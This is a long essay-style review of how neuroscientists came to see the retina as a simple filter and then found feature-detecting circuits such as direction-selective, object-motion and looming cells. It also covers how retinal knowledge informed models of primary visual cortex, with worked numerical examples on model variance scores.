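For Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the term x/2 has a variance of 0.25, and the whole response has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The linear fit therefore explains about 73% of the response's variance. The percentage is the same for ten subunits with independent noise, since both variances are ten times as large. Adding the best possible output curve N only raises it to about 76%.

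Suppose a fine grating puts five of this cell's ten subunits at +1 and five at −1. The cell's response is then 5, compared with 0 on a blank screen, where all ten signals are 0. But the signals sum to zero in both cases, so the linear model predicts no change in response, as does any linear-nonlinear model that weights the subunits equally. The noise method would find equal weights. The resulting model would show an ordinary receptive field centre and get a respectable score of 73%, but it would miss the cell's sensitivity to fine texture.

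The score would be even higher with a poorer stimulus. If the whole screen flickers uniformly, every subunit receives the same x, and the response is 10 × max(x, 0), which a linear-nonlinear model fits perfectly. So a model can score perfectly on one class of stimuli and still miss a whole function.

The gap is easier to overlook in real recordings, because a cell's response to the same stimulus varies from one trial to the next. If a model explained 73% of a recording, someone might attribute the rest to this variability. Repeating the same flicker many times and averaging the responses would show how much of the rest is noise, but not what the remaining part is for. A more direct test is to find stimuli for which the model predicts the same response and check whether the cell also responds the same way to them, as Enroth-Cugell and Robson did when they swapped the two halves.

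### Why the picture lasted

By 1966, researchers had found counterexamples in a frog, a rabbit and a cat. Gollisch and Meister attribute the view of the retina as a simple filter mainly to the stimuli used after that. In the late 1960s, vision researchers adopted engineering methods that measure a system by feeding it sine waves or white noise. These methods seemed much more rigorous than moving objects around with a magnet, and in many ways they were. But nearly all the receptive fields measured this way had the same centre-surround shape, so researchers concluded that the interesting computations must happen later, in the brain.

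The cells that resemble Lettvin's bug perceivers show how this happened. They fire when a patch of the image moves differently from its background, yet they appear to have an ordinary centre and surround when tested with white noise. That kind of movement is common in real life but essentially never occurs in noise, which samples all possible images without bias. Even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and an hour of flicker at 100 frames a second shows only 360,000 of them, so a particular meaningful pattern hardly ever appears.

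Engineering methods don't fully explain why the retina came to be seen as a simple filter, however. They also helped to establish the difference between X and Y cells, and a Y cell's response to fine gratings is easy to see in experiments that use them. It probably mattered more that researchers could accept Y cells without giving up the general view of the retina as a filter. They treated Y cells as a second class of cell with its own model. Y cells' nonlinearity made them sensitive to texture, but nobody associated them with a specific feature of the scene.

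Direction-selective cells were harder to fit into the filter account. Even in 1999, according to Meister and Berry, no quantitative model predicted how these cells respond to stimuli in general. Researchers could describe this striking exception only in words, whereas the filter account was quantitative and covered many cells. They understandably kept the filter account, although it did not explain direction-selective cells.

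Some of the evidence was also easy to dismiss because of the animals it came from. Lettvin and colleagues had explicitly limited their interpretation to the frog, which they chose partly because its eyes don't move to follow prey. Many researchers believed that cleverer animals leave more of the processing to the brain, which Gollisch and Meister call a myth. The primate retina is as intricate as that of other mammals, with about 17 known types of ganglion cell in 2010, but nearly all the physiological experiments on it had covered just two classes, the P and M cells. P cells are by far the most numerous and are close to linear, so a researcher who records from cells without selecting them by type will mostly find ones that fit the filter account.

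The myth is partly true. In roughly the central degree of primate vision, which people use for reading, there are about as many fibres as cones, so circuits that pool many subunits can't work. Elsewhere, the myth gives little reason to dismiss evidence from rabbits and cats, since much of the retina's detailed structure is the same in mice and humans.

The account also suited people who studied the rest of the visual system, because if the retina delivered a sharpened image, they could treat that image as a known input to the cortex. Gollisch and Meister write that nearly all neuroscientists working beyond the retina adopted this view, at least implicitly.

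Textbooks passed on the view of the retina as a simple filter. *The Retinal Representation*, a textbook chapter, illustrates ganglion cells with responses to gratings, a model centre-surround neuron and adaptation to background light. These are all real properties of the retina, and a student who learned them would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. In 2014, Roska and Meister described the filter view as still dominant in textbooks.

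Gollisch and Meister complained in 2010 that textbooks and reviews almost universally presented the retina as a simple prefilter, and they included Meister's own 1999 review with Berry. That seems a little harsh. The review does set out the prevailing view at length, and it concludes that compressing data is an important purpose of the retina's circuits. But Meister and Berry also criticized textbooks for portraying simple linear filtering, and wrote that a linear description is of "rather limited use" under conditions like those of natural vision. They admitted that nobody could predict a ganglion cell's firing with acceptable accuracy while an animal looks at a natural scene. They blamed this on the habit of studying vision with weak artificial stimuli, and recommended natural ones.

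The review doesn't suggest that many ganglion cells might have specialised jobs. Its authors knew that the model failed on natural scenes, where prediction mattered, but they mostly expected better models of the same code. This may be the most useful detail in the whole history, because it shows that careful researchers could notice an important failure in their account without inferring that whole functions were missing.

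### Fifty cell types

The retina's anatomy also gave reason to doubt the filter account, which holds that the retina adapts to the light level and sharpens the image. The horseshoe crab does both within its layer of photoreceptors, but the vertebrate retina has at least 50 types of cell, with very specific wiring. Gollisch and Meister present this as a paradox, because those two tasks don't seem to require the other 49 types.

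Two facts strengthen their argument. Mice and humans share so much of this structure that it probably does something useful. Systematic studies of ganglion cell responses also typically found only about 5 types, while anatomists had identified 15. Either several types did the same job or the stimuli didn't reveal their differences.

Lettvin and colleagues had reasoned similarly in 1959. They wrote of "nagging worries" about the idea that the retina merely reduces the data and leaves the interpretation to the brain. They asked why, in that case, it would have such a fine mosaic of receptors, only to blur the result over large, overlapping fields. They also noted that the branches of different ganglion cells were as distinct as different species of tree, and inferred that the cells work in different ways.

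The inference turned out to be correct, but it isn't reliable as a general rule. A retina could have surplus structure for other reasons, and several of them are partly true.

Some of the retina's structure exists to do a simple job under difficult conditions. Over a day, the light level varies by a factor of about a billion, while a neuron's firing rate varies by a factor of only about a hundred. In dim light, signals from the rods reach the ganglion cells through several elaborate pathways. Even if the retina only had to produce a sharp image at noon and at midnight, it might need many of these parts.

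Some of the variety among ganglion cells is duplication. Many come in ON and OFF versions, and Roska and Meister report evidence that one version is enough for much of vision. When researchers silenced all the ON ganglion cells in monkeys, the animals' visual behaviour changed only slightly. People with a mutation that should have a similar effect have no major visual defects in light bright enough for cones. Other ganglion cells have little to do with seeing images, and some of these help to stabilise the eyes.

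The most serious alternative is that the retina contains many simple filters. If ganglion cells differed in polarity, speed, receptive field size and colour preference, with two options for each, there would be 16 types. That is about as many as anatomists had found, and every type could follow the linear-nonlinear model exactly. The number of types is therefore evidence against a single filter, but it doesn't show that any cell detects movement or bugs.

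The number of cell types is also a crude measure of the number of functions, because circuits share parts. One kind of amacrine cell carries rod signals in dim light and helps detect approaching objects in daylight. So the number of cell types could underestimate the number of functions as easily as overestimate it. The horseshoe crab shows only that sharpening can be done with few resources, and evolution often produces designs that use more.

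The retina had more structure than a simple filter would need, which should have lowered confidence in the filter account but didn't show what was wrong with it. The recordings from rabbits and cats were much stronger evidence because they contradicted the account directly. The same caution applies to unexplained parts of artificial networks, such as the many small weights around InceptionV1's curve detectors, which could be important or have little effect.

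The anatomical argument was most useful for deciding which cells to study. When a cell type had a distinctive shape but no known function, researchers could try to find out what it did. By 2010 they could make a single cell type glow in the retinas of a line of mice and aim their electrodes at it. This helped them identify a type of ganglion cell that responds to approaching dark objects. They could easily have missed it by sampling cells at random.

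The filter account was partly right. Roska and Meister expect the debate to end in a compromise, in which a few types of ganglion cell are pixel sensors and many others detect specific features. The cat's X cells are close to ideal pixel sensors, and so are the P cells that serve the centre of the primate visual field, where a ganglion cell may receive most of its excitation from a single bipolar cell connected to a single cone.

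## What the retina computes, circuit by circuit

The filter account did not cover the ganglion cells that respond to specific features of a scene. Researchers now know what makes several of these cells fire and how the cells before them produce that response. The best-studied cases are cells that respond to movement in one direction, to an object moving differently from its background, or to an approaching dark object. In a fourth case, the joint activity of many cells marks the current position of a moving object.

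### Movement in one direction

In 1965, Barlow and Levick proposed a mechanism for the rabbit's direction-selective ganglion cells. Roska and Meister break it down into four ingredients. A moving object triggers both excitation and inhibition, but the inhibition comes from slightly to one side. The inhibition also arrives late. The ganglion cell responds only if the combined signal crosses a threshold. These steps happen separately in many small parts of the receptive field, so a tiny movement is enough to make the cell respond.

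Suppose a spot takes 30 milliseconds to travel between the place that triggers inhibition and the place that triggers excitation, and that inhibition takes 30 milliseconds longer than excitation to reach the ganglion cell. If the spot crosses the inhibitory place first, both signals arrive after 30 milliseconds and cancel. If it crosses the excitatory place first, excitation arrives immediately and inhibition arrives 60 milliseconds later, after the cell has fired.

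Matching these ingredients to actual cells took decades. Bipolar cells supply the excitation, and the inhibition comes from starburst amacrine cells, whose branches radiate from the cell body in all directions. A starburst cell receives input all along each branch but inhibits other cells only from the tips. Direction-selective cells stay silent when an object moves in one particular direction, called their null direction. In 2011 Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk reported that these cells connect mainly to starburst branches pointing in their null direction, by a ratio of ten to one. An object moving in that direction therefore crosses the starburst branch's inputs before it reaches the ganglion cell's own excitatory input, as the 1965 model requires.

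The starburst branches are also direction-selective. Their tips respond more strongly to movement away from the cell body than towards it, so movement in the ganglion cell's null direction produces the most inhibition. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs*, found wiring in the mouse that could contribute to this preference. Bipolar cells with sustained responses and those with brief ones contact the branches at different distances from the cell body. If the slower signals enter near the cell body and the faster ones further out, outward movement would make both reach the tip together.

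When researchers eliminated the starburst cells in mice, the animals showed marked deficits in visual behaviour, which gives the explanation some support. But the excitation that reaches the ganglion cell is already direction-selective, which the basic model doesn't predict. Starburst cells also release acetylcholine, which excites the ganglion cell, and Roska and Meister call the function of these synapses unclear.

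Direction-selective cells also have different jobs. Four types respond to both brightening and darkening, and each responds most to a different one of four directions. Movement in the surrounding area suppresses them, and they seem suited to detecting the local movement of objects. Three other types respond only to brightening and respond well when the whole image moves. Their fibres go only to a system that helps control eye movements.

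Species seem to share much of this circuit, with adjustments. *The vertebrate retina* (2024), a review of how retinal computation evolved, reports signs of starburst cells in all vertebrates and evidence that human eyes have kept at least part of the direction-selective circuit. Mouse and rabbit eyes differ greatly in size, so the image of the same moving object crosses their retinas at very different speeds. The synapses on their starburst cells are positioned differently as a result.

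### An object moving against its background

Detecting a moving object is harder than detecting movement, because the eyes never keep still. Even while a person looks steadily at one point, the image drifts across about 60 cones. A cell that responded to any movement would fire almost all the time.

In *Segregation of object and background motion in the retina* (2003), Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister looked for cells that solve this problem in isolated salamander and rabbit retinas. They projected a small patch of stripes onto the centre of a cell's receptive field and covered the rest of the retina with more stripes. Both sets jittered at random, much like the image in a drifting eye. In one condition they jittered together, as they would if only the eye were moving. In the other they followed separate paths, as if the patch were an object moving within the scene.

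Some cells fired vigorously when the paths differed and were almost silent when they matched. The centre of the receptive field received the same stimulus in both conditions, and the background moved by the same amount, so the difference in firing had to come from the relation between the two movements. Other cell types in the same retinas showed this effect much less or not at all.

The proposed circuit uses the subunits that explain the cat's Y cells. As the stripes move, they brighten some small areas and darken others, and each change in the right direction gives the ganglion cell a short pulse of excitation. An amacrine cell with long processes collects similar pulses from the surroundings and turns them into inhibition. In simplified form, the response is

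r(t) = max(E(t) − I(t), 0)

where E is the excitation from the centre and I the inhibition from the surround at time t. Suppose E has pulses at 100, 400 and 700 milliseconds. If the background moves with the centre, I has pulses at the same moments and r stays at zero. If the background moves separately and its pulses come at 250, 550 and 850 milliseconds, all three excitatory pulses get through.

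To test this, Ölveczky and colleagues moved both regions along the same path but with a delay in one. The suppression appeared only when the delay was close to zero, which suggested that the inhibition came in pulses about 100 milliseconds long. They then found an amacrine cell in the salamander that produced pulses of this length at the right moments and had processes more than a millimetre long. Strychnine, which blocks one kind of inhibition, largely removed the effect of the surround.

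Their model depends on the speed of movement but not its direction, so it also predicted that the cells would respond to exactly opposite movements of object and background as if the two were moving together. The real cells were suppressed in this condition, even though the object was moving relative to its background. The cells therefore miss such an object, but this rarely matters because few objects mirror the movements of the observer's eye.

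In *A retinal circuit that computes object motion* (2008), Baccus, Ölveczky and colleagues intervened more directly by injecting current into individual amacrine cells of this kind. This selectively reduced the input to the object-motion cells. The explanation therefore predicts both activity and the effects of changing a component.

Later studies in mice have complicated this account of the circuit. In *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion and provides feature-selective input*, Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015) found that an excitatory amacrine cell is already sensitive to object motion, so the ganglion cell doesn't detect it alone. In *Population-level geometric filtering generates motion-coherence selectivity in the retina*, Ramakrishna, Jo and colleagues (2026) revised the account of the inhibition too. If the surround added up all movement, a scene with many independently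 moving objects would produce a lot of inhibition, and the ganglion cell could miss the object in its centre.

They showed that the mouse's surround has more structure than this. The amacrine cells that produce it have densely branched middles and long outer branches that radiate like spokes. The outer parts of the surround respond best to movement along these spokes. When the whole image moves one way, the spokes parallel to that movement become active together and strongly inhibit the ganglion cell. When many objects move in different directions, few of them move along a spoke, and those that do activate their spokes at different times. Recordings confirmed that the ganglion cells still responded to an object among many others.

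The 2003 test with opposite movements couldn't have revealed this structure, since opposite movements lie along the same line. The salamander may not have the same structure, because its surround inhibition seemed to depend on the transmitter glycine, while the mouse's amacrine cells use GABA. The general explanation has lasted for more than twenty years, but its details differ between species and are still changing.

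### An approaching dark object

In 2009 Münch and colleagues described a mouse ganglion cell that fires strongly when a dark spot expands, as the image of an approaching object does, but hardly responds when the spot moves sideways. Darkening anywhere in the receptive field excites this cell through OFF bipolar cells, while brightening inhibits it through ON bipolar cells and AII amacrine cells. When a dark object moves sideways, its leading edge darkens part of the image and its trailing edge brightens another part, so excitation and inhibition cancel. When the object approaches, all its edges are leading edges, so the cell receives only excitation.

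The mouse's cell responds to an expanding dark spot even if the rest of the scene becomes brighter. A cell that just signalled total darkening would respond to the spot only if the total light decreased. Suppose the spot's edge darkens 10 small areas by 1 unit each while 90 others each brighten by 0.2. The total light increases by 8 units, so a linear OFF cell would not fire. But if the inhibitory pathway does not respond to any brightening below 0.5, excitation is 10, inhibition is 0, and the mouse's cell fires. A trailing edge that brightens 10 areas by 1 unit each would still produce enough inhibition to cancel the excitation.

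The AII cell receives its signal through electrical synapses, which are fast. Gollisch and Meister suggest that this speed lets the inhibition keep up with the excitation, even though the inhibitory signal passes through one more cell.

Frogs also have retinal cells that respond to approaching dark objects, but groups of these cells fire in synchronised oscillations when a large dark patch expands. When researchers suppressed the oscillations with a drug, the frogs no longer escaped from approaching objects. This is unusually direct evidence that an animal uses a particular retinal signal, although little is known about the circuit that generates it. In macaques, several types of ganglion cell also respond more strongly to approaching movement, including the M cells that physiologists had studied for decades.

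### The current position of a moving object

Cones take several tens of milliseconds to reach their peak response to light. In that time, a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. If the retina simply passed on the delayed image, ganglion cell activity would trail behind the object.

In 1999 Berry and colleagues found that the wave of firing among the ganglion cells travelled at a moving object's true position or even at its leading edge. According to Gollisch and Meister, this follows from two ordinary properties of the cells. Their receptive fields are wide, so an approaching object begins to excite a cell before reaching the middle of its field. The cell's sensitivity then drops soon after it starts to respond, which reduces the firing behind the object.

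A weighted average of the cells' positions shows the effect:

x = (n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of spikes from a cell whose receptive field is centred at xᵢ. Suppose an object moving right is at 200 micrometres, and four cells centred at 0, 100, 200 and 300 micrometres would fire 2, 4, 4 and 2 spikes if their sensitivity stayed constant. The spike-weighted average position is 150 micrometres, which is behind the object. If the loss of sensitivity reduces the counts to 0, 2, 4 and 2, the average is 200 micrometres.

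This correction works only at some speeds and fails for low-contrast objects. In salamanders, it works well for objects with the size and speed of the small insects they eat. It also depends on smooth movement. When an object turns sharply, the activity continues in the old direction for a few tens of milliseconds before catching up. When the object reverses, many cells near the turning point fire a burst together, which the brain might use to detect the error.

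Johnston and Lagnado (2015), in *General features of the retinal connectome determine the computation of motion anticipation*, proposed a different mechanism based on the goldfish. They found that each ganglion cell makes the correction within its own branches and needs inhibition to do so. If inhibitory inputs outnumber excitatory ones and both are randomly distributed, the correction works in every direction, and the average distance between inputs sets the speeds it can handle. Direction selectivity, by contrast, depends on very specific wiring. Researchers had known about the effect for sixteen years while its mechanism remained unsettled.

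The retina also responds to regularities in time. If a series of evenly spaced flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. This omitted-stimulus response requires both ON and OFF inputs but not inhibition from amacrine cells. In one model, the flashes set up an oscillation in the retina that continues after they stop. In another, combining ON and OFF signals is enough to produce the response. Gollisch and Meister did not decide between the two models.

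Another circuit works like a switch. In the salamander, a sudden movement of the image in the periphery makes some ganglion cells switch from signaling darkening (OFF) to signaling brightening (ON) for a few hundred milliseconds. In *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On* (2007), Geffen, de Vries and Meister identified an amacrine cell that could be responsible. Its activity changed the balance between ON and OFF signals in nearby ganglion cells by a factor of two. Nobody knows what the switch is for.

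### The same parts in different circuits

Most of these circuits apply a threshold to small signals before adding them up. In very dim light, the retina does this even at its first synapse, where a rod's response to a single photon has to stand out from the electrical noise in many other rods.

Suppose a bipolar cell receives signals from 25 rods, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3, and one photon adds a signal of 1. If the cell simply adds its inputs, the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √25 = 1.5, which is larger than the photon's signal. If each synapse blocks anything below 1, noise gets through any of the 25 synapses only about 1% of the time. But about half of the photon signals are also blocked, because noise pushes them below the threshold. Real mouse retinas lose between 50% and 75% of single-photon signals at the synapse between rods and bipolar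 cells.

Inhibition that cancels an unwanted signal is also common, but the unwanted signal differs from one circuit to another:

| What the circuit signals | What excites the cells | What prevents a response |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in one direction | Local changes in brightness | Delayed inhibition from one side |
| Movement against the background | Local changes in the centre | Simultaneous inhibition from the surround |
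| An approaching dark object | Local darkening | Inhibition from local brightening |
| The current position of an object | The object's approach to the receptive field | Loss of sensitivity, or inhibition within the cell's branches |

The resemblance has limits. Correcting for a moving object's position removes a delayed response behind the object, which differs from cancelling a signal common to two parts of the image. The omitted-stimulus response also doesn't require amacrine inhibition.

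Gollisch and Meister think these circuits also share a kind of output, one that another neuron could get in a single step by taking a weighted sum of the ganglion cells' activity. They reserve the word "computation" for such results. A linear filter doesn't count, because the same neuron could get its result directly from the photoreceptors. The object-motion cell does count, because its firing signals whether something is moving in its part of the image.

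The label "object-motion cell" is accurate for the inputs the cell normally receives, but not for all possible inputs. Every known ganglion cell also responds to a small spot flashing in the middle of its receptive field, so a spike from an object-motion cell doesn't have to mean that something moved. Roska and Meister reply that things rarely appear out of nowhere in natural vision, except after a blink. There is good evidence for this in the mouse, whose object-motion cell stayed completely silent when researchers showed the retina natural stimuli like those the animal's own movement produces.

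According to Roska and Meister, the feature detectors whose circuits they describe differ only in how they arrange the same few elements: ON and OFF bipolar cells, thresholds at their synapses, the addition of many small signals, narrow amacrine cells that reverse a signal's sign, and wide ones that carry inhibition sideways.

This favours studying recurring circuits, or motifs. Ölveczky and colleagues recognised that their cells responded to fine stripes as the cat's Y cells do, so they could reuse the subunit model. With only two free parameters, it reproduced the timing of the cells' firing in both salamanders and rabbits. The earlier work had made a later explanation easier, as people who start with simple cases hope it will.

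However, knowing a circuit's parts isn't enough to tell what it does. When ON and OFF signals both excite a ganglion cell, they help detect any small moving object, but when one excites the cell and the other inhibits it, they help detect an approaching dark object. Researchers mostly had to guess the task before looking for the circuit. These examples also come from within the retina, so they show that findings transfer between neighbouring circuits, but not that the same motifs explain anything deeper in the brain.

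### More types, and types that change

Counts of known ganglion cell types have grown steadily. Gollisch and Meister counted about 15 in mammals in 2010, and Roska and Meister about 20 in 2014. *Flexible Neural Hardware Supports Dynamic Computations in Retina* (Rivlin-Etzion, Grimes and Rieke, 2018) gave a range of 20 to 30, and the highest count mentioned earlier is 45. The counts depend on the species and on how finely researchers divide the cells, as well as on new discoveries. For example, direction-selective cells make up eight types if researchers count each preferred direction separately, but only three if they group the cells by whether they respond to brightening, darkening or both.

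The number of known types in the other classes has grown too. Recent studies of the mouse have found 14 types of bipolar cell and about 50 types of amacrine cell. With the ganglion cells, photoreceptors and one type of horizontal cell, the total is roughly 90 to 100 types, about twice the minimum of 50 given in 2010. Researchers still know little about how most amacrine types interact with bipolar cells.

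A cell's type doesn't always determine what it signals. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues describe large ganglion cells in the mouse, called ON alpha cells, that behave like the cat's X cells in dim light and like its Y cells in brighter light. They add up light linearly at about 0.5 photon absorptions per rod per second, but nonlinearly at about 100.

More light lowers the resting voltage of certain bipolar cells, which brings their synapses into a range where they pass on increases but not decreases. The threshold thus appears or disappears with the light level, and no connection has to grow or be lost. A researcher who tested these cells only in dim light would correctly find them linear there, but would be wrong to expect the same in brighter light.

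Some mouse ganglion cells respond only to brightening or only to darkening at one light level, but to both at another. Two studies found this effect but disagreed about how many cells it involves and which light levels make it strongest. One also found similar changes in the part of the thalamus that receives signals from the retina, so later processing doesn't seem to remove them entirely.

Direction-selective cells can reverse their preferred direction after less than a minute of repeated movement in very bright light. This finding may have little to do with normal vision. It came from retinas detached from the tissue that helps rods recover, so the rods may have stayed saturated for unnaturally long. But it shows that even a wiring diagram as detailed as the starburst circuit's doesn't fully determine what the circuit does.

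According to Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues, physiologists had long known about such changes, including the loss of surrounds in dim light, but hadn't expected that a cell could change the kind of information it carries.

### Where the filter account survives

The case against the filter account can also go too far, because a filter and a feature detector are not always separate mechanisms. Some sensitivity to features comes from the centre-surround organisation itself. *Center-surround interactions underlie bipolar cell motion sensitivity in the mouse retina* (2022) traces some of the retina's sensitivity to movement to bipolar cells, which Roska and Meister had described as essentially linear. *Classical center-surround receptive fields facilitate novel object detection in retinal bipolar cells* (2022) reports simulations in which early processing, before the amacrine cells, was enough to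 make bipolar cells sensitive to newly appearing objects.

Evidence also partly supports the theory that the retina removes redundancy. The theory predicts that nearby ganglion cells won't all send the same signal. Gollisch's group tested this by projecting natural photographs onto retinal tissue and moving them as eye movements would. Bernstein Network's *Jointly active when it matters* (2025), a press release on the study, reports that some classes of cell responded separately, as predicted, but other prominent classes tended to fire together when the image had high contrast or moved in certain directions.

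Gollisch suggests that cells firing together could help the brain distinguish important events from minor ones, such as a cloud passing in front of the sun. This is plausible, but the recordings show only when the cells fire together, not how the brain uses this. They do show that a single principle of efficient transmission can't explain the whole retina.

### A failure or a slow success?

By 2019 Meister was fairly satisfied with the state of the field. Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), record his view that "the core framework is in place", though there is more to learn. Models could explain something like 80% of the variance in the retina's responses to natural scenes. They worked well with simple model neurons and simple connections, without simulating each neuron in detail. Twenty years earlier, Meister and Berry had written that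 nobody could predict such responses with acceptable accuracy.

The 80% is a rough figure that doesn't refer to a particular cell type or species. Since then, deep networks fitted to recordings from several species have explained between about 45% and 71% of the predictable variance in responses to natural films. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much remains unexplained for many cells.

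A model can also explain a high percentage of the variance and still miss a function, as happened with white noise. Natural scenes are a better test because they include the events that feature detectors respond to, but some of those events are rare. Suppose a cell's ordinary responses have a variance of 4, and a rare event, such as an approaching predator, is present 1% of the time and adds 4 spikes to the response. The event contributes 4² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.16 to the variance, or less than 4% of the total. A model could miss it completely and still score 96%, even though the response to the predator could matter more to the animal than all the cell's other responses.

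The circuit studies are therefore better evidence of understanding than the overall score. In them, researchers identify what a cell responds to, explain which parts of the circuit produce the response, and predict what happens when an experimenter interferes. They can do most of this for the direction-selective and object-motion circuits. Many other ganglion cell types still have no such explanation, and Roska and Meister concluded in 2014 that more feature detectors probably remain to be found.

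The history looks more like a slow success than a failure. Later work has added to the early findings about particular cells and corrected details, but it hasn't overturned them. The four ingredients that Barlow and Levick proposed in 1965 are still part of the explanation of direction selectivity, and the frog's bug perceivers, described in 1959, have close counterparts in salamanders, rabbits and mice.

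Researchers generalized from cells and stimuli that suited the filter account. They were right about much of what they had measured but wrong to think that little else was there. Someone who says that researchers understand an early layer could make the same mistake, even if every individual explanation is correct.

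## What retinal knowledge contributed to understanding the rest of the brain

Neuroscientists studying areas beyond the retina relied on the filter account for decades, so their work tests how much an understanding of an early stage helps explain later ones. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex detect edges, and they were largely right. Explaining the rest of what those cells do has been much harder. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate the computing power of the whole brain, but his account of the retina left out many of its functions.

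### Edges from rows of spots

Signals from the retina reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus whose cells have centre-surround receptive fields much like those of ganglion cells. In the next stage, the primary visual cortex (V1), Hubel and Wiesel found that many cells respond strongly to a bar or edge at one orientation and weakly or not at all at others. They called such a cell simple if the bar also had to be in a particular place, and complex if its exact position mattered less.

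In 1962 they proposed that a simple cell gets its preference by adding up signals from LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row. Suppose five ON cells lie in a vertical row, and each has an output of 1 when a bright bar crosses its centre and 0 otherwise. If the V1 cell has a threshold of 3, its response is

r = max(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 3, 0)

A vertical bar along the row crosses all five centres, so the response is 2. A horizontal bar crosses only one centre, and a vertical bar too far to one side crosses none, so the response to either is 0. None of the five inputs prefers an orientation, so the preference comes entirely from their arrangement. If there were also a row of OFF cells next to the ON cells, the V1 cell would respond best to an edge between light and dark.

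Hubel and Wiesel thought later stages work the same way, each building its receptive fields from those of the stage before, so that earlier stages serve as a compositional base for later ones. For instance, a complex cell could combine the outputs of simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions.

Later recordings supported the proposal for simple cells. According to *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex*, Tanaka, and later Reid and Alonso, mapped receptive fields by averaging the stimuli that came before each spike. They found that LGN inputs match the ON and OFF regions of the V1 cells they connect to. *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony in the Emergence of Cortical Feature Selectivity* reports little if any dispute that direct LGN input establishes the basic orientation preference of cells in cortical layer 4,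 which receives this input.

The sum alone doesn't explain why orientation tuning in real V1 cells stays much the same when contrast changes. If the bar in the example becomes four times as strong, so that each input it crosses has an output of 4, a horizontal bar produces a response of 4 − 3 = 1, and the cell responds to the wrong orientation. Modellers have tried to explain the stable tuning and related properties by adding inhibition, and their models differ mainly in how strong the inhibition within the cortex is.

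Over about thirty years, researchers have also found mild orientation preferences in the retina, and in the LGN of every species studied, revising the assumption that the inputs to V1 have none. *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells* describes how V1 could strengthen these preferences. In the cat, they are much stronger for fine patterns than for coarse ones. If broad inhibition in V1 suppresses the responses to coarse patterns, the remaining responses are tuned to orientation. On this account, a V1 cell's tuning depends less on a neat row of inputs, although both mechanisms could contribute.

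Some V1 cells may not follow the proposal at all. Bereshpolova, Hei and colleagues (2020) note in *Three rules govern thalamocortical connectivity of fast-spike inhibitory interneurons in the visual cortex* that some cortical neurons receive highly selective input from the thalamus, but others don't.

V1 also combines signals from the two eyes. Its cells come to prefer similar orientations through both eyes, but *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex* points out that adding the two inputs doesn't automatically produce this match. The match requires visual experience during a critical period early in life, and even a perfect description of both retinas would leave it out.

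The proposal is still a success for a compositional base. It explains orientation preference, which is at most weak in the inputs, and its main point has held up through decades of more precise measurement. It worked even though the filter account was incomplete, because detecting an edge requires only local contrast, which that account described correctly. Hubel and Wiesel didn't need to know about object-motion cells. But they discovered orientation preference by recording from the cortex, and only afterwards used the properties of the cortex's inputs to explain it. Ewert worked in much the same order with the toad.

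### V1 after decades of study

In 2005 Olshausen and Field argued that most of V1's activity was still unexplained. Olshausen had put the share at 85% in the title of a talk, *What I think the other 85% is doing*. According to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells, and models of those two types often fail to predict how these other neurons respond to natural images.

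Gaps of this sort compound. If researchers had good data on 40% of the neurons, and their models explained 40% of the activity in those, they would have accounted for 16% of the total. Any such figure is rough, because nobody knows how the unsampled neurons behave.

Olshausen's own idea about the missing share was that the cortex infers what is in the world from ambiguous data. In the usual notation,

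P(E | D) ∝ P(D | E) × P(E)

where E is a possible state of the world and D is the data from the eye. Suppose a faint patch of an image is twice as likely to look as it does if there is an edge there as if there isn't. If the rest of the scene makes an edge three times as likely as no edge, the combined odds are six to one. Part of that calculation depends on information from outside the patch. Olshausen stressed that the cortex is full of recurrent connections, so V1 could get such information from areas deeper in the brain. To the extent that it does, the retina's output doesn't determine what V1 will do.

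In a related account, *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* trained a recurrent network on natural films, filtered roughly as the retina would filter them, to predict the input 40 milliseconds ahead. After training, 24% of the network's units were tuned to orientation and 57% to direction. Some resembled simple cells and others complex cells. So the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described are compatible with quite different views of what V1 is for.

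#### What the percentages measure

In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues showed two monkeys 1,450 photographs, and textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each and counted the spikes of each V1 neuron. They then fed the same images to VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, and predicted each neuron's spike count from a weighted sum of one layer's activity, passed through an exponential function.

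The first layer of VGG-19 explained 31% of the explainable variance in V1 responses. The share rose to 51.6% at the fifth of its 16 convolutional layers, then fell. A three-layer network trained directly on the recordings reached 49.8%. Both networks did better than the standard models of V1, which work reasonably well for gratings but not for natural images. One of those standard models, the linear-nonlinear model, has the same weakness in the retina.

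"Explainable" variance excludes differences between responses to the same image. If a neuron's spike counts have a variance of 10, and differences between images account for 3 of it, a model that captures 1.5 scores 50% but explains only 15% of the total. Cadena and colleagues also kept only neurons for which the stimulus explained at least 15% of the variance, which excluded more than a third of the neurons they recorded. In the remaining 166, the stimulus explained about 28% of the variance on average. A score of 51.6% therefore corresponds to very roughly one seventh of all the variation in these neurons' firing.

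In mice, some of the excluded variation reflects the animal's own movements rather than noise. That may not apply to monkeys, whose V1 doesn't seem to represent such variables, according to Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*.

#### Better predictions from smaller models

Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of six mice while showing them tens of thousands of natural images, and kept the 14,504 that responded reliably. Their best model explained 73% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for a linear-nonlinear model. On Cadena and colleagues' monkey data they reached 56%, and they reported the previous best as 50%.

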